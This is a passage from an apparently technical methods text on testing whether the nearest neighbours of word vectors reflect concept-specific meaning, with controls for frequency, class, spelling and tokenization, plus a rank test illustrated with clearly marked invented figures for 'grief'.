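The vectors are the same in both columns, but only the trimmed list can show what sets "grief" apart. Trimming may remove "sorrow", the associate closest in meaning, and the remaining words concern the circumstances of grief more than the feeling. A pass would therefore support a claim about association with death and loss. The researcher should trim the list before looking at any neighbours. A similar list for "shame" is also worth making, to check that "shame" scores higher on it than "grief" does. If no emotion word stands out on its own list, the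 lists may be at fault.

### Where class labels come from and how they fail

WordNet sorts word meanings into broad files such as motion, food and feeling. These files cover a large vocabulary, but a word with several meanings can belong to more than one. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) assigned each word to the file of its first meaning in WordNet. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia text with every word tagged by part of speech, so that the verb "run" and the noun "run" had separate vectors, and then checked whether each word's neighbours came from the same file.

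WordNet's first meaning of "follow" puts it under motion. Its five nearest neighbours were "precede", "coincide", "culminate", "result" and "prompt", none of which is a motion verb. These neighbours fit the meaning in "a long war followed", so the vector is reasonable and the label is wrong for this text. WordNet's files can also separate near-synonyms. "Have" is in the file for possession, but its neighbour "possess" did not count as being in the same class.

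Preparing the text causes some apparent errors. "Nickname" and "dub" were neighbours of "know" because the program reduced every word to its dictionary form, which turned "known as" into "know as".

Category norms are people's ratings of how well an item fits a category. Shani and colleagues digitised three collections from the 1970s, in which an orange is a typical fruit and a squash is a poor example, a difference that a yes-or-no label would miss. But norms cover few words, mostly names for concrete things, and can be hard to check against WordNet, which had no entry for 141 of the words in these collections.

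A researcher can also ask people to sort words into piles, then count how often two words end up in the same pile. This works for any vocabulary small enough to sort, but the piles depend on which words are in the set. If the set has only emotion words, people might put "grief" with "shame" because both are unpleasant. If it also included "coffin" and "cemetery", some would put "grief" with those.

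*Probing for Semantic Classes* used the links in Wikipedia articles to tell whether "apple" meant the fruit or the company, and gave the word both classes. The fine-grained labels for the linked pages were noisy. Karl Marx, for example, was labelled both an author and a politician in every sentence that mentioned him. The researchers therefore kept only 34 broad classes, such as person and food.

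Wrong labels are particularly harmful in the reference set. If "follow" were used as a same-class reference word for "chase", "chase" might stand out only because "follow" rarely describes motion in the training text. To guard against this, researchers can read a sample of sentences for each reference word and check that the intended meaning is the usual one.

### What neighbour purity measures

Xue and colleagues calculated purity for 1,669 verbs and 4,927 nouns that each occurred at least 10,000 times. They considered only neighbours of the same part of speech with at least 1,000 occurrences, so part of speech could not raise the score. When word2vec was trained on one word of context on either side, an average of 37% of a verb's ten nearest neighbours and 48% of a noun's came from its own file. With five words on either side, the figures fell to 34% and 43%, probably because wider windows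 favour associated words over words of the same kind.

Purity should be compared with the chance that a random neighbour belongs to the target's class, which equals that class's share of the candidates. With 15 equally large verb files and 26 equally large noun files, this chance would be 7% for verbs and 4% for nouns. Real files differ in size, which raises the average chance, but the neighbourhoods still clearly reflect class.

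Purity can increase while a space loses finer distinctions. Xue and colleagues shortened the noun vectors from 300 numbers to 100 by keeping the directions in which nouns varied most. With the narrow window, purity rose from 0.477 to 0.484, while the correlation with human ratings of noun similarity fell from 0.469 to 0.431. The wide window gave the same pattern. The changes in purity are small and the researchers did not test them for significance, but the results don't support the idea that a purer neighbourhood is more precise.

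*Probing for Semantic Classes* found that a word's five nearest neighbours came from 1.42 times as many different classes when vectors had 400 numbers as when they had 200. A logistic regression still predicted the words' classes slightly better from the longer vectors, so the class information had not been lost. The researchers suggest that longer vectors have room for the peculiarities of individual words, which then influence the neighbours. But random variation in the extra numbers could also have mixed the neighbourhoods, so a mix of classes among the neighbours is not evidence of concept-specific information.

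### Evidence that vectors carry class

In 2019, researchers tested how much information about semantic class static word vectors contain. They trained a separate classifier for each of 34 classes and tested the classifiers on 44,250 nouns and names, half of which belonged to more than one class. They scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 only if the classifiers find every correct class and make no false predictions. The best score from ordinary word vectors was 0.797, compared with 0.273 for random guesses based on how common each class was. Classifying words by their nearest neighbours scored at most 0.749, so a neighbourhood can miss class information that a trained classifier finds.

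Grindrod and Grindrod tested RoBERTa's token vectors without a classifier. For each of their 200 clusters, they compared the distribution of each of five psychological ratings among its words with the distributions in 100,000 random sets of the same size. One cluster centred on words like "horrible", "bizarre" and "ridiculous". Of its 340 words with a pleasantness rating, 79% scored below 4, compared with 18% of all rated words, a difference far outside the range of the random sets. In total, 73 clusters differed from chance on at least one rating, including 60 on concreteness and 27 on pleasantness. The researchers caution that a cluster may reflect some other property that is correlated with the rating.

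The words nearest the centre of another cluster were "frustration", "sadness", "anxiety", "turmoil" and "excitement". This resembles the interchangeable space described earlier, but it doesn't prove that RoBERTa's vectors fail to distinguish these feelings. The 200 clusters divide 50,265 tokens, an average of about 250 each, so many emotion words would be grouped together even if their vectors differed in useful ways.

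### Evidence of differences inside a class

Typicality ratings can help test what vectors contain beyond class. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether more typical members had vectors closer to the category's vector. For input vectors, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most of the language models, but 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large and 0.35 to 0.44 for word2vec, depending on the collection. The layers that best separated the categories generally did worse on typicality than the input vectors.

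So a model can group the birds together without arranging them as people would. The exact figures need caution, because the paper's text describes a comparison with the category's name, while its tables describe a comparison with the centre of a cluster. The scores for broad categories are also inconsistent. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for input vectors, but the appendix has no score above 0.27 for BERT-large on any collection. Typicality is only one of many ways members differ, so a vector could capture everything that distinguishes a penguin from a robin and still not place the robin closer to "bird".

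Many languages use a single word for two concepts that English separates, such as bark and skin, or drinking and eating. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tested whether such concepts also have similar vectors in NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. The study took words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, placed each word in the English sentence "I saw a [word] near the river", and averaged the cosine similarity of each pair of concepts' vectors across the languages. A database of word meanings around the world supplied the number of language families in which each pair shares a word.

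| Pairs compared | Mean cosine: name shared in three or more families | Mean cosine: name never shared |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Same part of speech | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Same semantic category | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Semantic class could explain the gap in the first row, which compares 201 pairs that share a name with 3,258 that never do. Things that share a name are often of the same kind, while most of the other pairs combine unrelated things. The last row rules this out for Mathewson's eight categories, because the gap there is just as large. Within categories, the rank correlation between cosine and the number of families also rises from 0.13 to 0.32. The gap in the first row barely changes when each pair's average includes only languages that use two different words, so it does not arise simply because the model received the same word twice.

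This is good evidence that the vectors contain more than broad class, but the categories were as wide as "nature" and "actions". Drinking and eating are both ways of taking something in, so a narrower class might account for their similarity. The pairs also overlap, since each concept belongs to 100 of them, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. Training on translations from languages with one word for both concepts could also make their vectors more similar. That would explain how the model learned the relation, but the result would then be weak evidence about models trained on English alone.

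Mathewson also found that colour words, when ranked along the direction in which their vectors varied most, closely followed the order in which languages tend to acquire colour terms, from black and white to purple, pink and orange. The rank correlation was 0.93 over ten terms. But the early terms are probably also more common. Controlling for word length, which is related to frequency, lowered the ordinary correlation over eleven terms from 0.89 to 0.70. Even words from a single class therefore have to be matched for frequency.

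### Opposites and other members of the class

Opposites are among the hardest words to tell apart because they occur in so many of the same sentences. Prices can rise or fall, for example. In Xue and colleagues' lists, the first neighbour of "male" is "female" and the first neighbour of "follow" is "precede". Of the five neighbours listed for "male", only "female" counted as belonging to its class, so the only neighbour that raised its purity score was its opposite.

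Token vectors also tend to group opposites together, but not every pair. One of Grindrod and Grindrod's clusters centred on "smaller", "bigger", "better", "stronger" and "larger". But strong words of praise, such as "fantastic" and "magnificent", were in a different cluster from "horrible" and "disgusting". A test of whether a model separates opposites therefore has to use the words in question.

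An opposite is most useful as a reference word, provided it matches the target in frequency. It should not be on the associate list, though free-association data may put it there because people often respond to a cue with its opposite. If "joy" were on the list for "grief", a vector that captured only that grief is an emotion could score a point for having "joy" as a neighbour.

For some words, trimming the associate list leaves almost nothing. People associate both "buy" and "sell" with shops, prices and markets, and "Tuesday" shares most of its associates with "Wednesday". A test based on the few remaining associates could easily fail even if the model distinguishes the two words. A direct test of the relation, such as whether the model can correctly predict which day comes next, would be more informative.

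Such words can be told apart in text by the other words that appear near only one of them. Xue and colleagues trained one set of vectors on only the verbs in Wikipedia, a second on the verbs plus each line's adverbs, and a third with the adverbs replaced by the same number of random words from the line. With vectors of 100 numbers and the narrow window, the correlation with human ratings of verb similarity was 0.289 for verbs alone, 0.288 with random words and 0.327 with adverbs. At that length and above, adverbs also helped for opposites and for verbs of the same kind, each tested separately. This is probably because different verbs take different adverbs, as in "whisper softly" and "shout loudly", although the experiment did not test individual adverbs.

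### When the same-class comparison is too strict

Comparing "grief" with other emotion words cancels out what it shares with them, so this comparison can't test the weaker claim that the model treats "grief" as an emotion. Comparing it with words from other classes can test that claim, and emotion words among its neighbours then count as evidence.

A word's class can also be in question. To find out whether the vector for "apple" mainly represents the fruit or the company, a researcher should compare it with both foods and companies. Comparing it only with other fruits would cancel out the difference between the two meanings. A general word such as "emotion" is also hard to test, because its associates include "anger", "shame" and the other members of the class it names. Those words are likely to be near one another too, so "emotion" might not stand out from them even if its vector were accurate.

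How strict the test is depends on how narrow the class is. The options for "grief" might be:

| Reference words | What the vector must carry for "grief" to stand out |
|---|---|
| outcome, belief, oath, era | more than frequency |
| shame, pride, envy, jealousy | more than being an emotion |
| shame, envy, jealousy | more than being an unpleasant emotion |
| mourning, bereavement | a difference between grief and its near-synonyms |

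"Pride" is the only pleasant emotion in the set. If "grief" differs from "pride" but not from the other three, its vector may encode only that grief is unpleasant. The third row therefore best suits a claim about the concept of grief, although a real test would need more than three words. The fourth row is too strict for that claim, since a vector could represent grief well without distinguishing it from mourning.

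## Ruling out spelling, word parts and tokenization

Three of the ten invented neighbours of "grief" are spelled like it. "Griefs" is its plural, while "relief" and "belief" only share its last three letters. Matching the reference words for frequency and class does not correct for this, because surface form can raise or lower a word's score independently of both. One associate counts three times if "funeral", "Funeral" and "funerals" each take a place in the neighbourhood of "grief", and fewer places are left for associates if "brief", "relief" and "belief" take three.

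### How spelling gets into a vector

The tokenizer replaces each token with a number, and the language model looks up the vector for that number, so it does not receive a word's letters. Before training, "piece" is no closer to "Piece" than to any other token. Any resemblance between two words has to come from training or from tokens they share.

Many tokens are near-copies of other tokens. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) explains that most tokenizers have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front of it. "The", "the" and "THE" typically have separate entries too, so one word can have as many as six. The model learns each entry's vector from that entry's own occurrences, and the vectors are close together because the entries occur in similar contexts. But the rarer forms of a common word may receive as few updates as a rare word.

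Words made up of several tokens can also share some of those tokens. For example, *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) notes that one of OpenAI's embedding models splits "dignity" into "d", "ign" and "ity". Endings can have their own vectors, and *Language-Independent Tokenisation Rivals Language-Specific Tokenisation for Word Similarity Prediction* (2020) found that the nearest neighbours of "ed" and "ing" were verbs that often take those endings. A researcher who averages the vectors of a word's tokens therefore mixes the ending's associations into the word's vector.

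Similar spelling can also be a by-product of similar use. Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) made an early count of neighbour types in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*. They used dictionaries to automatically label the neighbours of 908 words, balanced across four parts of speech and four frequency bands as far as the vocabulary allowed. The table shows the types among each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours for GloVe and two versions of word2vec, Skip-Gram and CBOW (which predicts a word from its surroundings). A neighbour can belong to more than one type.

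| Type of neighbour | CBOW | GloVe | Skip-Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper noun | 30.4% | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| Misspelling | 13.5% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| Shares a stem, prefix or suffix, or both are compounds | 4.5% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Synonym | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Synonyms make up a tiny share of these long lists, which is unsurprising because few words have more than a handful. The misspellings are more informative, although the category is rough because it includes any string that is missing from the dictionaries and has an unusual mix of letters, punctuation or digits. All three methods treat a word as an indivisible symbol, so they cannot have placed a misspelling near the correct word because the two share letters. People use the misspelling in the same contexts as the correct word. A neighbour that looks like the target may therefore be there because of its meaning.

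FastText does use letters, and the seven nearest neighbours that Rogers and colleagues list for "color" include "$color", "@color" and "barcolor". A version of word2vec trained on grammatical relations gave "colour", "colors" and "coloration", but also "hue" and "hues".

### The nearest neighbours of "piece" in Gemma 2

A published list shows how much room variants can take up in a language model. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, was studying how Google's open model Gemma 2 processes phrases such as "a piece of cake", and needed words that could replace "piece". He listed the 39 tokens whose input vectors had the highest cosine with it. They fall into four groups:

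| Kind of token | Number | Examples, with cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Other forms of "piece" | 9 | "pieces" (0.76), "Piece" (0.75), "PIECE" (0.72) |
| Fragments of these forms | 4 | "piec" (0.41), "ECES" (0.29), "iece" (0.27) |
| Translations and their fragments | 21 | "pieza" (0.53), "morceau" (0.42), "Stück" (0.40) |
| Other English words | 5 | "chunk" (0.32), "peace" (0.29), "fragment" (0.28), "bits" (0.28), "slice" (0.28) |

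Nine of the ten nearest neighbours are forms of "piece", and the other is the Spanish "pieza". "Chunk" and "slice", which Gomes judged the best replacements, rank 28th and 38th. This pattern is probably common. According to *Representational Capacity*, clusters of variants account for much of the unusually high similarity in the token tables of many models, while words related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", are less similar.

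The capitalised forms "Piece" and "PIECE" would be near "piece" in any model that had learned to treat them as the same word, whatever it had learned about the word's meaning. The translations "morceau" and "Stück" have almost no letters in common with "piece", so spelling can't explain why they are near it. Other translations, such as "pieza", "pezzo" and "pièce", resemble "piece" in both spelling and meaning, so they don't help to separate the two explanations.

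Translations still take up places among the nearest neighbours, and they can't match anything on a list of English associates. The simplest solution is to keep only English words as candidates. The researcher can then test translations separately, for example by checking whether the German "Trauer" is closer to "grief" than to "shame".

Among the English words that aren't forms of "piece", "peace" is the second-nearest neighbour, ahead of "fragment", "bits" and "slice". Its lead over "fragment" is only 0.006, but "peace" and "piece" are unrelated in meaning. Since the input table contains no letters, the most likely reason is that people confuse the two words in writing, as in "piece of mind". The model may also have learned that they look or sound alike from text about spelling or rhyme. We can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

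### Merging variants and removing relatives

The researcher first merges variants and removes a word's relatives, because these steps change which words can be neighbours. The researcher then matches the reference words, and uses look-alike competitors and an untrained network to measure how much form still influences the neighbours.

To merge variants, the researcher keeps one token per word, usually the lower-case form with a space in front, and must delete the rest from the candidate list before searching for neighbours. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, four forms of "dignified" were among the 25 nearest neighbours of "dignity", and the table shows only the first. Hiding the other three leaves at most 22 different words. Deleting them before the search would let the next three words move up.

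Averaging the variants' vectors can mix different meanings, because tokens that differ only by a space often mean different things. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) examined 100 such pairs at their first occurrences in the training data and found highly similar meanings in 53. In about half of the others, the contexts were clearly different. For example, "he" with a space is a pronoun, but without one it can be part of "breathe". The rest were very short pieces such as "sche", which occurs in both "schemed" and "Nietzsche". Pairs that differed only in capitals or a plural ending were generally very close in meaning, with exceptions such as "Polish" and "polish".

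Merging leaves relatives such as "grieve" and "grievous" in the list. They are related to "grief" in meaning, so a model isn't wrong to place them nearby. But both explanations predict these neighbours, so they can't help us choose between the two. The researcher should delete the relatives of the target and of every reference word from the candidate list, so that every word's neighbours come from the same candidates.

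A dictionary of word families is safer for this than a search for matching letters. *Representational Capacity* tested whether "king" minus "man" plus "woman" leads to "queen", and "queen" appeared in the top 40 after it left out every token containing "king", "woman" or "women". That rule was good enough there, but it would also exclude "making" and "thinking". The same rule for "grief" would miss "grieve".

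### Matching length, tokens and look-alikes

The reference words for "grief" are already single tokens of similar length, but they may differ in how many look-alikes they have. Changing, adding or removing one letter turns "shame" into "share", "shape", "shade", "shake" or "same", while "brief" is almost the only common word that differs from "grief" by one letter. If a model's vectors reflect spelling, more of the nearest neighbours of "shame" will be look-alikes, and "grief" could score higher for that reason alone.

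The researcher can count the candidates one edit away from each word and include this number in the balance check. For words of several tokens, the researcher can also count the candidates that share a token with the word.

### Look-alikes as competitors

"Relief" and "belief" are not relatives of "grief", so the rules so far leave them in. They should stay, because they show how strongly form affects the neighbourhood. A more systematic test gives each word two partners, one similar in meaning and one similar in spelling, and compares each partner's cosine with the word. The partners for "grief" could be "sorrow" and "brief".

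One simple measure of similar spelling is:

letter overlap = distinct letters in both words / distinct letters in either word

"Grief" and "brief" share four of their six distinct letters, an overlap of 0.67. "Grief" and "sorrow" share one of eight, or 0.13. The measure ignores the order of the letters, so "listen" and "silent" have an overlap of 1. Counting the edits needed to turn one word into the other takes order into account.

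If "sorrow" is closer to "grief" than "brief" is, spelling can't be the reason, because "brief" is spelled more like "grief". One such comparison proves little, so the researcher needs many sets of three words. In each set, the synonym and the similarly spelled word should be about equally common, because otherwise frequency could determine which of them is closer.

### The untrained network

The last control is to repeat the analysis with an untrained network of the same architecture. Its weights are random, so any pattern in its neighbourhoods comes from the architecture, the tokenizer or how the researcher built the vectors.

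FastText can give two words similar vectors before any training because they share spelling. When it uses only runs of three characters, it represents "grief" and "brief" each as the sum of six vectors, including one for the whole word, and the two words share three of them. If all the vectors start out random, equally long and roughly at right angles, the two words have a cosine of about 3/6, or 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 after training would therefore not show that FastText had learned anything about either word.

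An untrained language model shows the effect of shared tokens, but not similarities of form that arise in training, because "piece" and "Piece" start with unrelated random vectors. It therefore doesn't replace merging such variants.

### Words rendered as images

In a study from October 2026, Gjølbye and colleagues used nearly all of these controls to test whether models trained only on images, without captions or labels, had learned what written words mean. Such a model receives a word only as a shape, so the obvious explanation for any two neighbours is that they look alike.

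They tested fourteen image networks. Eleven, including four versions of Meta's DINOv3, were trained on images alone. Two, CLIP-B and SigLIP2-B, were trained on images with captions, and one was untrained. For comparison, they gave the words as text to three sizes of the text model Qwen3-Embedding.

The vocabulary had 1,481 words and names and 80 pseudowords, all in lower case and three to ten letters long. The pseudowords served only as extra candidates and in the average used for centring. The researchers placed every item on the same 96 photographs, which contained no other text. Font, size, colour and position varied between photographs but were the same for every item within each photograph.

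Each word image had a control image in which a scrambled patch replaced the letters. To make it, the researchers broke the pattern of the letters down into waves and shifted the waves at random. This largely keeps the amount of coarse and fine detail but destroys the letters. The word's vector was then:

v(w) = average over photographs of [f(word image) − f(control image)] − average over the vocabulary

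Here f is the network's response to an image. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the photograph and of having something printed on it. The qualitative conclusions were the same using the word images without the control images.

The main spelling test used 150 sets of three words, such as "torch", its synonym "flashlight" and the one-edit competitor "touch". The researchers also paired 60 countries with their capitals. In each case they checked whether the partner was among the word's ten nearest neighbours, with all 1,560 other items as candidates. They calculated neighbour purity for 384 nouns from six categories and 192 brands from six industries.

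### What the models retrieved

The table gives the results for the two largest DINOv3 models, H and 7B, beside the most useful comparisons.

| Measure | Chance | Untrained | DINOv3-H | DINOv3-7B | CLIP-B | Qwen3 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in the top ten | 0.6% | 2% | 60% | 60% | 55% | 60–98% |
| Synonym in the top ten | 0.6% | 0.7% | 6% | 10% | 20% | 69–74% |
| One-edit word in the top ten | 0.6% | 33% | 61% | 62% | 85% | 21–26% |
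| Neighbour purity, nouns | 16% | 18% | 27% | 31% | 30% | 71% |
| Neighbour purity, brands | 16% | 18% | 35% | 33% | 34% | 63–75% |

The untrained network found the one-edit word for a third of the anchors, more than 50 times the chance rate. Of the 150 one-edit words, 135 differ from the anchor by a substituted letter, which leaves most of the picture unchanged. A comparison with chance alone would greatly overestimate what a trained model had learned about spelling. DINOv2-G, a large model from the previous generation, found 37% of the one-edit words but only 8% of a set of plurals and base forms. An extra letter shifts the rest of a centred word, so this model was probably responding to overlapping shapes rather than to spelling.

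The result for capitals is much harder to explain by form. The untrained network found one capital in 60, and related pairs had a letter overlap at most 0.0125 higher than random pairs of the same lengths. The two large DINOv3 models are not independent evidence, because Meta trained the H model to imitate the 7B model. The result also doesn't show how they learned to connect capitals with countries. DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, so "Berlin" and "Germany" may often have appeared in the same picture.

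The result was much weaker for synonyms, with 9 successes out of 150 for DINOv3-H and 15 for DINOv3-7B. The nearest neighbour of "petrol" matched it in meaning in one model and in spelling in the other. In the H model, "gasoline" came first with a cosine of 0.68 and "patrol" second with 0.46. In the 7B model, "patrol" came first with 0.70 and "gasoline" second with 0.68.

The synonym was closer than the one-edit word in 14 of the 150 sets of three words for DINOv3-H, 17 for DINOv3-7B and 30 for the untrained network. The counts were lower for the trained models because the similarity of one-edit words had risen more than that of synonyms. The similarity of synonyms rose from 0.3 standard deviations above the average pair in the untrained network to 0.9 in both DINOv3 models, while that of one-edit words rose from 1.8 to about 3. The counts alone don't show that synonyms became more similar,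 so it makes sense to report both similarities as well as which partner was closer.

No vision model reliably placed synonyms nearer than antonyms. In 50 sets such as "brave", "bold" and "cowardly", the synonym was closer 27 times for DINOv3-H and 23 times for DINOv3-7B, close to the 25 expected by chance. CLIP-B and one DINOv2 model did slightly better, with 33 and 34, but neither result remained significant after correction for the number of models. For the text models, the synonym was closer in 48 to 50 sets.

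The text models also showed form effects. They found 21–26% of the one-edit words, far more than chance. In 35 sets such as "disappear", "vanish" and "appear", they placed the synonym closer than the look-alike only 20 to 26 times. The study had no untrained text model, so it doesn't show how much of this came from shared tokens. Still, these results are a good reason to include look-alike competitors when testing language models, too.

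### Spelling clusters and shuffled labels

Words from one category may also look alike. Many names for devices end in "-er", for example, so a network that grouped words by their endings would seem to recognise devices. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore described each noun by its runs of two to four letters and sorted the nouns into four spelling clusters. Each cluster had to contain 16 words from each of the six categories, so a word's cluster gave no information about its category.

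They then allowed only neighbours from the noun's own cluster. Chance is about 16%, since 15 of the 95 candidates are from the right category. Both large DINOv3 models remained above the untrained network, but the paper gives no figures for this result, so it's unclear how much of their lead was left.

To control for length, the researchers also divided the words into three length groups, shuffled the category labels within each group 2,000 times and recalculated the purity after each shuffle. Both models had higher purity with the real labels than in any shuffle. However, the untrained network's result was also significant (p = 0.04 for both nouns and brands), so beating the shuffled labels is not enough to show that a model has learned meaning. The lead over the untrained network is better evidence.

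The untrained network did fail a stricter test. The researchers averaged the vectors of half the nouns in each category and assigned each remaining noun to the category with the closest average. The untrained network was right 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected from guessing, while the large DINOv3 models were right 37% and 40% of the time.

Agreement between two models is also not enough to show that their neighbours reflect meaning. Vision models with no detectable knowledge of meaning shared up to 5% of their ten nearest neighbours with the text models, compared with 12–14% for the large DINOv3 models and 0.6% by chance. Even the untrained network agreed with the text models more than it did in any of 1,000 shuffles among words of the same length.

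The most convincing control for spelling compared words with photographs, which have no spelling. For each of 200 names, such as "tiger", the researchers compared the word's vector with the average vector for photographs of each of 1,000 kinds of thing. In DINOv3-H, the right kind was among the ten closest for 65% of the names, compared with 1% by chance and 0.5% in the untrained network. The figure was the same when they used only photographs without detected text. In DINOv3-7B, it was 33%. Photographs can't help much with words such as "grief", but translations with a different spelling could serve as a similar control in a language model.

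### Where the study's controls were looser

Balancing the clusters does not remove every link between spelling and category. A cluster can contain equal numbers of devices and plants even if its devices mostly end in "-er" and its plants don't. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that links with suffixes and word length may remain. Requiring equal numbers probably also forced some words into clusters that fit their spelling poorly.

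They controlled frequency much less closely than spelling. They aimed for words that occur at least once per million words, but 15 capitals, 152 nouns and 121 brands were rarer. Within the sets of three words, the most common word was typically 6 times as frequent as the rarest in the one-edit list, 9 times in the antonym list and 21 times in the "disappear" list. The most closely matched designs for neighbourhood tests keep this ratio below 2. The frequencies also came from ordinary text, and may be quite different for the words in photographs.

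Frequency is still an unlikely explanation for the capitals, because it would have to pair "germany" with "berlin" rather than another capital that is about as common. It is a more plausible explanation for part of the synonym result, where there are so few successes that even a modest tendency for equally common words to be neighbours could account for some of them.

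## Scoring the neighbourhoods and testing the difference

After fixing the vectors, candidate neighbours and reference words, the researcher can look at the neighbourhoods for the first time. The figures for "grief" below are invented.

### The specificity score

A word's specificity score is the share of its k nearest neighbours that are on the target's associate list:

specificity(w) = (number of w's k nearest neighbours on the list) / k

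The list used for scoring is always the target's, even when w is a reference word. For example, when the target is "grief", the reference word "shame" gets a point for each of its neighbours that is related to grief, whether or not that neighbour is related to shame.

Before any corrections, four of the ten neighbours of "grief" ("sorrow", "sadness", "funeral" and "widow") were on its list of eight associates. Deleting the plural "griefs" frees one place, and centring frees another by removing the hub "outcome". If "anguish" and "tears", which are also on the list, fill these places, six of the ten neighbours are associates and "grief" scores 0.60. The other four neighbours are "relief", "shame", "belief" and "jealousy".

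With eight associates, no word can score above 0.80 when k = 10, or above 0.16 when k = 50. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same k and the same list of associates. A random neighbourhood's score is not a useful baseline, because almost any vector that carries some meaning will score higher.

The score ignores the order of the neighbours and how close they are to the word. The average cosine between a word and all eight associates would use this information and produce fewer ties. But it would give higher scores to words that are close to everything, and would no longer describe the neighbourhood.

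### The associate list

Association norms list the words that people give in response to a cue. The Small World of Words, one of the largest for English, covers more than 12,000 cues. The researcher looks up "grief" and keeps every response that, say, at least 2 in 100 people gave.

The other common source, a thesaurus, lists words with similar meanings. Its list for "grief" would consist almost entirely of emotion words, so other emotions would score well on it too. Norms also supply "funeral" and "widow", so they are better for separating grief from other emotions. The researcher should still remove opposites and words linked only by sound, following a written rule.

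A language model can easily produce a list of associations, but the list would not be independent of the vectors. Schiekiera and colleagues compared each model's neighbourhoods with a consensus of seven other models and found that 51–56% of the neighbours were the same. A list from one language model could therefore share another model's peculiarities, and the test would count these as evidence of meaning.

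The researcher has to fix the list before seeing any neighbours. Otherwise, they could easily notice "relief" among the neighbours of "grief", reason that people often feel relief when a long illness ends in death, and add it to the list, raising the score to 0.70. The reasoning may be sound, but nobody has searched the neighbours of "envy" and "oath" for words with some connection to grief.

The list must exclude the target and all the reference words, because a word can't be its own neighbour. If the list included the reference word "shame", the target "grief" could gain a point for having "shame" as a neighbour, but "shame" could not gain that point. If the list included "grief", every reference word would have an extra chance to score that "grief" lacked.

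### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Whether other words also reach the associates of "grief" is a separate question from whether the model does better on "grief" than on other words. The table, where each row gives one word's scores on three lists, shows why the answers can differ.

| Neighbours of | List for "grief" (invented) | List for "shame" (invented) | List for "era" (invented) |
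|---|---|---|---|
| grief | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| shame | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| era | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The column for the "grief" list shows whether its associates are specific to "grief". In that column, "grief" has the highest score at 0.60, ahead of "shame" at 0.40. The diagonal gives each word's score on its own list, which shows how well the model does on each word. The highest score on the diagonal is 0.70, for "era".

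To claim that the neighbourhood of "grief" is concept-specific, a researcher needs to compare scores within the column. Comparing scores along the diagonal suits a different claim, such as that the model represents emotions less well than periods of history. Diagonal scores are also harder to interpret, because a low score may come from a short or badly chosen list. If "shame" had scored 0.10 on its own list, the researcher should have suspected the list before the model.

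### The rank test

The simplest test ranks the target among its reference words. If R reference words take part and r of them score at least as high as the target, the p-value is:

p = (r + 1) / (R + 1)

The target counts as one of the R + 1 words. If nothing distinguished it from the others, it would be equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of coming first would be 1 in R + 1. The formula counts ties against the target, which makes the test slightly too strict when k = 10, because only eleven scores are possible and ties are common.

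The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the target and the reference words must be interchangeable apart from the meaning under test. A mismatch in the number of senses, for example, breaks this assumption, and so does choosing the target after looking at its neighbours. Someone who reads the neighbours of 50 words and then tests "grief" because its list looked striking has chosen a word that was already likely to score well.

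### The result for "grief"

Suppose the researcher draws 199 words that match "grief" in frequency and surface form, whatever their class, and finds 19 emotion words that also match. The table shows how many words in each set reached each score.

| Specificity score | Frequency-matched words (invented) | Emotion words (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 132 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
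| 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Three of the 199 frequency-matched words score at least 0.60, so p = 4/200 = 0.02. Frequency is therefore unlikely to explain the score of "grief". If the three words were "despair", "misery" and "tragedy", two of them would be emotions, which would suggest that class matters a great deal.

Three of the 19 emotion words also score at least 0.60, so p = 4/20 = 0.20. This test does not show that "grief" differs from other emotions.

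The averages split the score of "grief" into three parts:

| Part | Calculation (invented) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | average of frequency-matched words | 0.05 |
| Class | 0.38 − 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Remainder | 0.60 − 0.38 | 0.22 |

More than half of the score for "grief" comes from its being an emotion word. The remainder, about two neighbours out of ten, can't be attributed solely to the concept of grief, because it also includes luck and the effects of anything the researcher didn't match. The scores of the 19 emotion words have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so "grief" is only 1.3 standard deviations above their average.

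The p-value of 0.20 does not prove that the vector lacks anything specific to grief. With 19 reference words, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which "grief" could reach only by scoring higher than all of them. If "grief" scored higher than 95% of all comparable emotion words, the chance that it would score higher than 19 drawn at random would be 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, so the test would usually miss the difference. Even if "grief" scored higher than 99% of them, the test would miss the difference about one time in six.

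If the 19 words are a random sample of emotion words, a 95% confidence interval for the share that score as high as "grief" runs from 3% to 40%, so "grief" could be exceptional or fairly ordinary.

More reference words would help, but English may not have many more emotion nouns of the right frequency. The researcher could also remove the associates that suit any emotion from the list. With only "funeral", "widow", "tears" and "loss" left, "grief" scores 0.30, and p falls to 0.05 if none of the 19 emotion words scores that high. The researcher must decide before scoring which list the conclusion will rest on, because trying both and reporting the better result raises the chance of a false positive.

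### Other values of k

There is no correct value of k, so the test should not depend on one. The table repeats it for four values.

| k | Score of "grief" (invented) | As high among 199 matched words | p | As high among 19 emotion words | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.20 |
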